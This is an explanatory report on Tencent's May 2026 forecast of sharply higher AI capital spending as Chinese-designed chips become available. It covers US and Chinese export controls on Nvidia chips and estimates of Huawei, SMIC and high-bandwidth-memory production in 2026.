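# Tencent's plan to raise AI spending as the supply of Chinese-made chips improves

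## What did Tencent say about AI spending in May 2026?

Tencent Holdings is a Chinese internet company founded in Shenzhen in 1998 and still based there. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2004. Its best-known product is WeChat, called Weixin in mainland China, an app for messages, payments and small programs that run inside it. The two versions together had 1.43 billion monthly users in March 2026. In its results slides, Tencent (2026) ranks itself first in the world by games revenue, first in China by number of mobile payment users, and second in China by revenue from cloud platforms, on which customers build their own software. In the first quarter of 2026, games, social networks and subscriptions brought in 49% of its revenue, advertising 19%, and a segment that combines payments, other financial services and cloud computing 31%.

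Tencent executives told analysts on a conference call about the company's quarterly results on 13 May 2026 that they expected spending on AI infrastructure to rise substantially, especially in the second half of the year, because more Chinese-designed AI chips were becoming available. Tencent had been short of AI chips until then because foreign ones were restricted and there was too little factory capacity to make Chinese ones.

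Four executives spoke for Tencent: Ma Huateng (known in English as Pony Ma), the founder, chairman and chief executive; Martin Lau (Lau Chi Ping), the president; James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer; and John Lo (Lo Shek Hon), the chief financial officer. At a shareholders' meeting on the day of the May results, someone asked Ma whether Tencent lagged in AI. *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* (Zhang, 2026) reports his reply that a year earlier the company had thought it was aboard the ship, then found the ship was leaking. Ma said the company was now standing on board but could not yet sit down.

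### Capex, chips and fabs

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company commits in a given period to things it will use for years. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026) defines it as mainly computer equipment, components, software, data centres, land use rights, offices and intellectual property other than media content, so the total covers more than AI. Tencent spreads the cost of a server over its working life as depreciation, which means capex reduces profit gradually. Tencent can also pay for capex in a different quarter from the one in which it records it. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded capex of RMB 31.9 billion but paid out RMB 37.0 billion for capex.

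An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. A computer's central processor, or CPU, can run any program but does comparatively few things at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of simple operations at once. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images and the American company Nvidia now sells for AI. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one kind of work, so it is less flexible than a GPU. On the May call, Tencent's executives spoke of Chinese-designed ASICs in one answer and Chinese-designed GPUs in another, apparently meaning the same supply, so their wording is weak evidence of which products Tencent was buying.

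The executives used only the word "designed" for the Chinese chips, and a chip designed in China is not always made there. Many companies that design chips own no factory and send their designs to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. The fab may be in another country.

Tencent needs AI chips for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers over very large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer users, and the industry measures it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. Lau emphasized on the call that the cost of inference grows with use. In older internet services, he said, users' own devices did most of the computing and the company paid mainly for bandwidth, whereas every additional user of an AI product costs Tencent a good deal. Tencent released its newest language model, a preview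 version of Hy3, in April 2026, and Lau said its token usage was at least ten times that of the previous model.

### The statements on the call

Kenneth Fong, an analyst at the bank UBS, said Tencent's global peers had been putting 80% or even 100% of their operating cash flow into AI capex, compared with roughly 35% at Tencent in the latest quarter, but that many of those peers had also seen their free cash flow and return on equity decline. Fong asked for a more precise capex figure for 2026 and how Tencent would measure the return.

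Tencent gave no figure in reply. It said demand for AI services was growing, both from its own products and from outside users of its models, and that it was now more confident in its earlier guidance that capex would be higher than in 2025. It told investors to expect a "substantial increase", especially in the second half, as "more China designed ASICs become available to us month by month". Tencent said it would judge results by revenue and profit in advertising and games, capability and usage in new AI products, and revenue and market share in the cloud business.

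An automatic transcript, Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), attributes this answer to Ma, very probably by mistake. Cheng (2026), in *Tencent is putting AI into everything, but when will it pay off?*, attributes the same words to Mitchell, and both Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Tencent's AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*, credit Mitchell with the forecast. At least one other label in the transcript also looks wrong, because the analyst responds to an answer under Lo's name with "Thank you, James". The remarks about fabs are also under Lo's name, so they are best credited to management in general.

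Lau had already told journalists on 18 March that Tencent aimed to raise capex in 2026, though he did not say by how much (Mo and Kim, 2026, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*). Capex had been about RMB 79 billion in 2025 and RMB 77 billion in 2024, and Lau said the 2025 figure fell below the company's expectations because it could not get enough advanced chips. On that day's earnings call, executives said they had already ordered a "substantially higher volume of compute". The March edition of Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026), a written summary of the call, reports that they expected GPU deployment to accelerate in the second half of the year, with rented capacity, high-end imported GPUs that had become available again, and growing volumes of domestic GPUs.

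In March, Tencent had already forecast an increase in AI spending for the second half, citing rented capacity, imported GPUs and Chinese-designed chips as sources of supply. In May, it forecast a substantial increase, and Mitchell cited only Chinese-designed chips. Mitchell did not say that Tencent had given up on the other two sources, and one reply on a call is not enough to infer that it had.

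Later, Alex Liu of Bank of America asked how Tencent was dividing its scarce computing capacity among its AI projects. Mitchell replied that Tencent had already "paid the price" of putting its internal services ahead of Tencent Cloud, which rents computing to other companies. He said that most large technology companies with a cloud business have one main internal use for their GPUs, whereas Tencent had several, including the Hy models, advertising and games. Tencent had been able to supply them all at once, he said, because it had not been active in leasing out GPUs. He said Tencent Cloud would receive more capacity and grow faster as the supply of Chinese-designed GPUs increased over the rest of 2026.

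In the earlier answer to Fong, Mitchell had gone further and said that Tencent Cloud had not had enough GPUs even to begin serving external customers. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Tencent's slides for the quarter list GPUs among the products through which AI demand had raised cloud revenue. So Tencent Cloud did rent out some GPU capacity, but little compared with what customers wanted.

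Management discussed manufacturing in reply to a question from Charlene Liu of HSBC. She said that American companies had moved on from a shortage of GPUs to shortages of CPUs and networking chips, which carry data between servers, and asked whether Tencent expected the same. Management explained why GPUs had been scarcer in China than elsewhere, then said the problem was easing because Chinese-designed ASICs were "seeing more supply from fabs within China" and more from fabs in neighbouring countries. It did not name the countries or the fabs. The May edition of Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026) gives the same claim in slightly different words, with manufacturing support "at home and nearby", so the reference to foreign fabs is unlikely to be an error in the automatic transcript.

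This detail is easily lost in retelling. The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026), for example, reports Mitchell as referring to domestically produced AI chips. Management's claim was broader and less secure, because part of the new supply depended on factories outside China.

CPUs and networking chips, by contrast, were not holding Tencent back. Management said the company had bought them in quantity for many years, from Intel and AMD among others, and that suppliers were now negotiating three- to five-year agreements with customers whose demand they expected to grow. Tencent had secured a good supply for itself in this way, management said, though in March Mitchell had described the supply of CPUs and memory as tight across the industry. Liu had not asked about memory, and management did not mention it in its answer.

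### The first quarter and the 35%

Tencent gave the forecast as it reported a quarter of steady growth, though Lim noted that revenue fell short of analysts' expectations. Revenue was RMB 196.5 billion (about $28.9 billion), and capital expenditure was RMB 31.9 billion (about $4.7 billion).

| RMB billion | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 180.0 | 194.4 | 196.5 |
| Capex | 27.5 | 19.6 | 31.9 |
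| Free cash flow | 47.1 | 34.0 | 56.7 |
| Net cash at end of quarter | 90.2 | 107.1 | 146.9 |

Tencent reports free cash flow as cash from operations minus payments for capex, media content and leases. Net cash is cash and deposits minus borrowings.

Fong did not explain how UBS had reached 35%, but Tencent's accounts give a similar figure. Tencent generated RMB 101.4 billion in cash from operations during the quarter and spent RMB 37.0 billion of it on capex payments, or a little over 36%. Using recorded capex instead of payments, the share is about 31%. Neither figure measures AI spending alone. Tencent described the payments as primarily in support of AI, so they could also cover offices and ordinary servers.

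If Tencent had spent like the peers in Fong's comparison, its capex for those three months would have been between RMB 81 billion and RMB 101 billion. With its other payments unchanged, its free cash flow would have been between RMB 13 billion and minus RMB 8 billion, instead of RMB 56.7 billion. The company could therefore afford to spend much more, but doing so would use up most of its free cash flow. It also held stakes in listed companies worth RMB 547 billion. Mitchell told another analyst that Tencent was selling parts of its investment portfolio faster, which would let it keep buying back shares while AI investment rose.

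According to Lau, Tencent had planned to invest more in 2025 but could not get the chips, so the low percentage is poor evidence that the company was unwilling to spend. If so, capex depended more on chip deliveries than on the budget, and more chips would let spending rise, which is the logic of Mitchell's forecast. Outsiders could not check Lau's account, however, because Tencent had not published its original plan for 2025 or the size of the shortfall.

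### What Tencent left open

Tencent did not give an amount or a range for 2026. Mitchell did not say whether "substantial" was relative to 2025 or to the first half of 2026. Dolphin Research understood him to mean a sharp rise over 2025, with a further increase in the second half. That is the natural reading, but others are possible.

The one figure for AI spending in circulation dated from March. According to Yicai's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says* (2026), Lau said that Tencent had invested RMB 18 billion in new AI products in 2025 and expected to more than double that in 2026. The sum covers the Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot and similar products. It excludes AI for the existing businesses, so it is not a forecast of the company's total spending on chips and data centres.

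The executives also did not name the suppliers of the Chinese chips or say how many Tencent would buy. They did not say what share of the new capacity would be domestic, or whether the chips would be used for training, inference or both. Without that share, nobody outside the company could tell whether domestic chips would account for most of the increase or only add to purchases of other equipment. The forecast also depended on suppliers being able to deliver. The Decoder contrasted Mitchell's optimism with a Bloomberg report from the same day about serious shortages of chips, circuit boards and optical parts, and said that if suppliers could not keep up, Tencent's plans might stall or hardware prices might rise. Higher prices would make the forecast harder to test, because they increase capex without adding computing power.

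An increase over 2025 would not be enough to confirm the forecast, because if every quarter of 2026 only matched the first, capex would still total about RMB 128 billion, some 60% more than in 2025. Exceeding the second half of 2025 would be an even weaker test. Operating capex, which includes servers and makes up nearly all of the total, was RMB 16.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and, judging by the growth rate Lo gave in March, about RMB 12 billion in the third. It was RMB 31.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in those two quarters combined.

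The relevant comparison is between capex in the first and second halves of 2026. Reuters' *Tencent Q2 revenue climbs 11 percent on AI-driven ad gains* (2026) reports that capex reached RMB 52.8 billion in the second quarter. That brought the first-half total to RMB 84.7 billion, and second-half capex would have to be well above this for Tencent to meet its plan.

Even if capex rises as forecast, that alone would not confirm Mitchell's explanation, because Tencent could have bought imported chips or paid more for the same equipment. His explanation holds only if Chinese-designed chips make up a sizeable part of what Tencent added and deliveries grew during the year. Tencent's results divide capex only into operating and non-operating, so the evidence has to come from later statements by management and from the chip industry.

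The promise to Tencent Cloud is easier to check. If the business received more GPUs to rent out, its revenue, one of the two measures Mitchell chose for it, should have grown faster than before. The baseline is the first quarter, when revenue grew by a high-teens percentage, according to Mitchell's August remarks in Tencent's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

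## Why was Tencent short of AI chips?

The US and Chinese governments both restricted which foreign chips Tencent could buy. The United States barred exports of the best ones to China. Chinese authorities then discouraged or blocked purchases of the weaker ones that the United States still allowed, because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese factories made too few domestic chips to replace the foreign ones. In December 2025, the US House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a newspaper report that the Chinese government was rationing the capacity of SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, in favour of the chip designer Huawei.

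Until mid-2025, US rules determined which foreign chips Tencent could get. After that, Chinese policy mattered at least as much, and by 2026 it was more restrictive than the US rules.

### From the first controls to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export controls. Companies need a licence from BIS to export a controlled chip. BIS announces in advance whether it will review applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse almost all of them.

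In October 2022 BIS placed controls on the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading GPUs for data centres. In response, Nvidia altered both for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The altered versions, the A800 and H800, exchanged data with neighbouring chips at only 400 gigabytes a second, slow enough to fall outside the rules. The lower speed mainly affected training, which spreads one model over many chips that must constantly swap results. Chinese companies could buy both altered chips without a licence, and the AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

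BIS closed this gap in 2023 by basing its export controls on a chip's total processing performance, which is its operations per second weighted by the length of the numbers in bits, and its performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area. Slowing the connection between chips no longer exempted them, so the controls extended to the A800 and H800.

In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores. The H20 kept high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory placed beside the chip to feed it data quickly. That made it better suited to running language models (inference) than to training them, because inference requires rereading the model's internal numbers from memory for each new token.

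Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until April 2025, and Tencent was among the buyers. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Tencent had bought more AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to meet demand, but did not say which chips. In April, Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quoted a group that said Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this was "very likely in breach" of a separate US restriction on chips for supercomputers. If the group was right about the facility, Tencent was relying on the H20 for training as well as inference.

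### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the requirement took effect and another $2.5 billion of orders it could not ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. Part of the $4.6 billion came from customers stockpiling chips before the curbs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*.

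The US government reversed itself in July. Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that officials had promised Nvidia licences for the H20 and given AMD, its main American competitor, a similar assurance about its MI308 chip. The US and China were in trade talks at the time, and China had agreed to allow more rare-earth exports. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" in those talks. In August the administration announced it would take 15% of the proceeds from the licensed sales.

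Nvidia sold few H20 chips to China under licence. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of August that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in its latest quarter. Nvidia later put its total H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million, little more than 1% of its H20 sales in the ten weeks before the ban.

By then the Chinese government had itself begun to obstruct the sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, after the US approval it raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's competition regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the authorities also summoned Nvidia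 over the H20 and barred foreign chips from state data centres.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may have used the security concerns to press for better chips and for disclosures about Nvidia's technology. China may also have wanted to protect the market for domestic chips. Whatever its motives, Tencent had almost no legal source of new Nvidia chips for its data centres in mainland China in the second half of 2025.

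### Permission for the H200

The United States then made a much larger concession. On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 and is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. It is still about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Goel in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

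The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and that chips that entered the United States on their way to China incurred a 25% tariff.

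China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), also had to approve every purchase. According to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, Reuters reported that China agreed in January to import several hundred thousand H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* gives a combined total of more than 400,000 for Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But by the middle of May Nvidia had not shipped any, even though the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent, to buy the chip, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

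When Mitchell made his forecast on 13 May, Tencent had American permission to buy a large number of H200s but had received none. That gave him good reason to leave out the imported GPUs that executives had cited in March.

China softened its position in July. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s. Companies would have to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs. Analysts described the plan as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training chips while domestic chipmakers caught up. A few days later, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

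Tencent and ByteDance each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Hong Kong had little room for the chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that 100,000 H200s in servers would draw about 125 megawatts, more than a fifth of the city's total data-centre capacity.

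The stock of H200s in Hong Kong kept growing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were in storage there in November, pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, then announced that the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

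### What the shortage did to Tencent in 2025

Tencent's capex fell from RMB 27.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to about RMB 19 billion in the second and RMB 13.0 billion in the third, which was 24% lower than a year earlier (Tencent, 2025).

Tencent had told investors to expect capex in the "low teens" as a percentage of 2025 revenue, after about 12% in 2024. On the third-quarter earnings call, Tencent (2025) lowered this guidance, saying only that capex would be below the earlier range but above the 2024 amount. When an analyst asked whether the reason was chip supply, a new AI strategy or lower expectations of token use, management said it was chip supply.

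Capex for the year came to about RMB 79 billion, or between 10% and 11% of revenue. If the "low teens" in Tencent's earlier guidance meant 12% or 13% of revenue, the company had expected to spend between RMB 90 billion and RMB 98 billion, so it spent between RMB 11 billion and RMB 19 billion less than expected. This is an estimate, because Tencent never stated the plan in yuan.

Chips account for only part of the 24% fall in capex in the third quarter. Tencent's operating capex fell 18% to RMB 12 billion, which Lo attributed to the supply chain. Non-operating capex fell 59% to RMB 1 billion, because Tencent had spent unusually heavily on construction a year earlier. These figures imply that total capex was about RMB 4 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2024, and that roughly a third of the difference came from construction.

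The shortage mostly affected Tencent Cloud, because Tencent supplied its own products with chips first. Mo and Goh (2025), in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*, quote Lau as saying on the call that cloud revenue would have grown faster with enough AI chips.

Revenue from business services, which include the cloud business, still rose by a percentage in the teens. Cloud customers also buy storage, databases and ordinary computing, which Tencent could supply without AI chips. Abroad, Tencent kept using A100s and H100s in its cloud and games businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*.

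### Was Tencent cautious by choice?

Some observers read the figures differently. KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* presented the fall in capex as restraint. On the call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether Tencent was being too timid and might lose the market for AI applications to companies with better models or larger budgets.

According to Sun, who covered the call for TMTPost, Lau replied that Tencent had enough GPUs for internal use and was still improving its Hy models. Morningstar took this as reassurance that US restrictions would not derail Tencent's AI plans. It pointed out that advertising revenue growth had accelerated to 21%, partly because of a better AI model for choosing advertisements.

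This reply seems to conflict with the explanation for the missed guidance, since it is unclear why a lack of chips would have reduced Tencent's spending if it had all the GPUs it needed. The two statements can both be true if Tencent would have rented out most of the missing chips, and Lau did say on the same call that supply was limiting cloud revenue. Yicai Global also reports that Tencent had kept a sizeable reserve of chips, which would have been enough to run its own products through a few quarters of short supply.

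On this reading, the shortage was real, but its size depended on what Tencent wanted to do. A company trying to build a large GPU rental business would have run short sooner and complained more. Lau also had reasons to make both statements whether or not they were true, since one reassured investors about Tencent's products and the other excused the low spending.

Tencent was not short of money. In the third quarter of 2025 it generated free cash flow of RMB 58.5 billion and spent RMB 19.2 billion buying back its own shares, well above its capex. This fits either explanation, because Tencent would have had cash left over whether it could not get chips or did not want them.

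The timing suggests that a shortage of chips, rather than caution, held back Tencent's spending. Tencent bought more chips in late 2024, when it could still import the H20, and its guidance for 2025 implied higher spending. Its capex then fell in the two quarters after the H20 ban, while Nvidia's H20 sales to China all but stopped. Caution could explain this pattern only if Tencent had happened to decide to spend less just as the chips ran out.

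Tencent's capex rose again in the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, before any H200s had arrived, so the company must have bought other things. Domestic chips may have become easier to get, as Mitchell's forecast implies. Tencent may also have become more willing to use chips it had passed over in 2025, which would mean that the earlier shortage was partly a matter of preference. Tencent has not published what it bought in either period, so outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributed.

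Alibaba and ByteDance faced the same rules, and US licensing data allow a comparison between them and Tencent for 2026. The data, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, cover applications from December 2025 to May 2026. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) gives the totals for Tencent and Alibaba, and *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) divides the approvals by supplier.

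| | Tencent | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips requested | 150,000 | about 950,000 | not reported |
| Nvidia chips approved by the US | 75,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| AMD chips approved by the US | 75,000 | none | about 75,000 |
| H200s reported to have reached the mainland by August 2026 | about 10,000 | none | about 10,000 |

The AMD licence for Tencent named a subsidiary, Orient Power Holdings. BIS approved Tencent's full request even though in January 2025 the Pentagon had put the company on its list of businesses linked to the Chinese military. The committee's data listed all these orders as approved but not shipped. The data also suggest that the Financial Times figure of up to 100,000 H200s for each company was somewhat too high.

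The size of the request for Tencent may be a poor guide to how many chips it wanted. The request for Alibaba was more than six times as large, which seems to support the charge that Tencent was cautious. But the approvals repeatedly came in blocks of 75,000 chips per supplier, including one for AMD sales to the ride-hailing company Didi. This looks like a ceiling that BIS applied to each buyer. If Tencent and its suppliers knew about the ceiling, they had no reason to ask for more. Alibaba also has a larger cloud business, so it has more use for chips that it can rent out.

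There is no sign in the delivery figures that Tencent fell behind through lack of effort. It received its first H200s at the same time as ByteDance and in about the same quantity. Alibaba may have caught up by November, when AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. These figures are only indirect evidence about 2025, for which no comparable count of each company's purchases exists. They are clearer evidence about 2026, when Tencent had US permission to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips and had received about 10,000. A larger request to BIS would have made no difference while the NDRC held back the rest.

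## Where do the additional domestic chips come from, and did supply catch up with demand?

Most of the additional chips probably come from Huawei. SMIC makes the processors in these chips, and memory was the scarcest component in 2026. Chinese companies shipped far more AI chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but supply did not catch up with demand. Much of the increase only replaced lost Nvidia sales, while the use of AI in China grew several times over. Supply still improved for Tencent, which had more computing capacity to rent out by November.

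### From design to server

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and memory beside them holds the data. Different companies design the chip, make the logic dies, make the memory and join the parts, so the slowest of them determines how many chips reach customers.

China has many AI chip designers, so design is not what limits supply. Besides Huawei, they include Cambricon, Hygon, Enflame, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) describes a sellers' market in which a designer that secures production capacity can count on customers.

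SMIC is the main manufacturer of these designs. It makes Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950PR, on a 7-nanometre-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). China cannot import extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, so SMIC prints each fine layer in several exposures with older Dutch machines. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) says that pushing the machines this far often makes the yield, or the share of dies that work, low and inconsistent.

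Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips differ. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough machines for about 70,000 a month at its two Shanghai plants, and that Chinese capacity could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026 if fabs run by Huawei and Hua Hong start up as planned. AI chips get only part of this capacity because SMIC also makes processors for Huawei's phones. Phone processors are less wasteful to make because they are small, and this gave SMIC a commercial reason to prefer them.

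High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories. Manufacturers stack thin memory dies and wire them together vertically, and one bad die or connection can ruin a stack. If each of eight dies had a 95% chance of surviving the process, about two-thirds of the stacks would work. The leading producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the US government tightened controls on their sales to China in December 2024. According to American Affairs, CXMT is the only mainland company with a well-documented path to making HBM in meaningful quantities, and it will probably make mostly older generations in 2026. A smaller company, XMC, is also starting production.

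Packaging companies then mount the logic dies and the memory on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studied Huawei's production, names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as the main Chinese firms. It regards packaging as one of the country's strengths but assumes that one package in five fails, and each failure wastes the good dies and memory inside. Huawei's planned chips hold more silicon per package, so failures will be more likely and more expensive.

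Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so memory capacity that CXMT adds after July produces no AI chips until the following year.

The chips go onto circuit boards, which go into servers and racks, and a shortage of parts limited this assembly. Bloomberg Law's *China's AI Suppliers Can't Keep Up as Component Shortages Bite* (2026), published just before Tencent's May call, quotes Xiang Xiaotian, a director at a Shanghai investment firm, who expected no relief soon, "certainly not within 2026". The Decoder's *China's AI suppliers can't keep up as critical component shortages hit production* adds that Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical links for data centres, raised its prepayments to suppliers more than tenfold in the first quarter, to RMB 1.5 billion. Foxconn Industrial Internet also stockpiled materials.

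Optical parts matter more for Huawei's systems than for Nvidia's. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs within one rack by copper cable. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips spread over 16 racks connected by optical links, and Huawei plans to release a successor in the fourth quarter of 2026 that connects up to 8,192 chips. A shortage of optical parts could therefore delay domestic systems even when the chips are ready.

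### From wafers to finished chips

To see how much each stage matters, suppose SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of Patel and colleagues' figure for 2026, to a chip like the Ascend 950. Epoch AI says the Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

SMIC does not publish its yields, so they have to be assumed. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for a Huawei phone processor measuring 137 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. A 70% yield at 137 square millimetres implies a D of about 0.0026, which gives a yield of 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 12% for one of 800. Epoch AI thinks this drop in yield is why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, whose two logic dies measure about 665 square millimetres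 each.

| Stage | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 a month for a year | 120,000 wafers |
| Dies on each wafer | 300-millimetre wafer, whole dies only | about 143 |
| Working dies on each wafer | 35% yield | about 50 |
| Chips from each wafer before packaging | two dies per chip | about 25 |
| Finished chips from each wafer | 80% packaging yield | about 20 |
| Finished chips in a year | all of the above | about 2.4 million |

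If the line started in January and the whole process took five months, only seven months of wafers would become chips by December, giving about 1.4 million chips. Output also depends on the yield. A full year's wafers would give about 1.4 million chips at a 20% yield and 3.4 million at 50%.

There would not be enough memory for these chips. The HBM version of the Ascend 950 uses four stacks. If a fifth of the packages failed, 2.4 million finished chips would require about 12 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026, enough for 400,000 chips if Huawei got them all. SMIC could make the logic dies for those 400,000 chips with fewer than 2,000 wafers a month.

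Forecasts that count only logic dies can therefore be far too high. American Affairs cites a calculation by the analyst TP Huang that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would yield three million AI chips a year, and treats this as the upper bound. That total is correct only if the 100,000 wafers are a full year's output. At 100,000 wafers a month, the capacity the article describes, the total would be 36 million a year, and neither figure accounts for memory supply.

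### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip output from the company's memory supply, assuming that memory would run out before logic dies or packaging capacity. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies, but the 950PR probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory, similar to that in phones, while the 950DT needs modern HBM. The older 910C can use the HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung before the American controls took effect.

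| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The stockpile estimate starts from the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million, and that its production up to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs, at eight stacks each and with the same packaging losses. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei used smuggled memory in place of part of the stockpile in 2025.

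For Chinese HBM, the estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. Most of the growth comes too late to count in 2026. Treating the forecasts as year-end rates and allowing five months for production reduces the estimate of Huawei's chips with domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT keeps to this schedule, far more domestic HBM will go into finished chips in 2027.

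Only 16% of the 1.5 million chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About a third would use foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out during the year. Epoch AI therefore calls HBM the main bottleneck. In 2026, Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, but only 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory. Altogether, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure could stay around 1% until 2028.

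Several inputs to Epoch AI's estimate are guesses. It inferred the quantity of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two Asian distributors and an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and it calls that figure highly speculative. Its view of the 950PR's memory is based partly on what appears to be a photograph of the chip. Huawei has given its memory brand names but has not said who makes it. An error in the smuggling estimate would not change the total much, though, because the 950PR accounts for half of it and does not depend on HBM.

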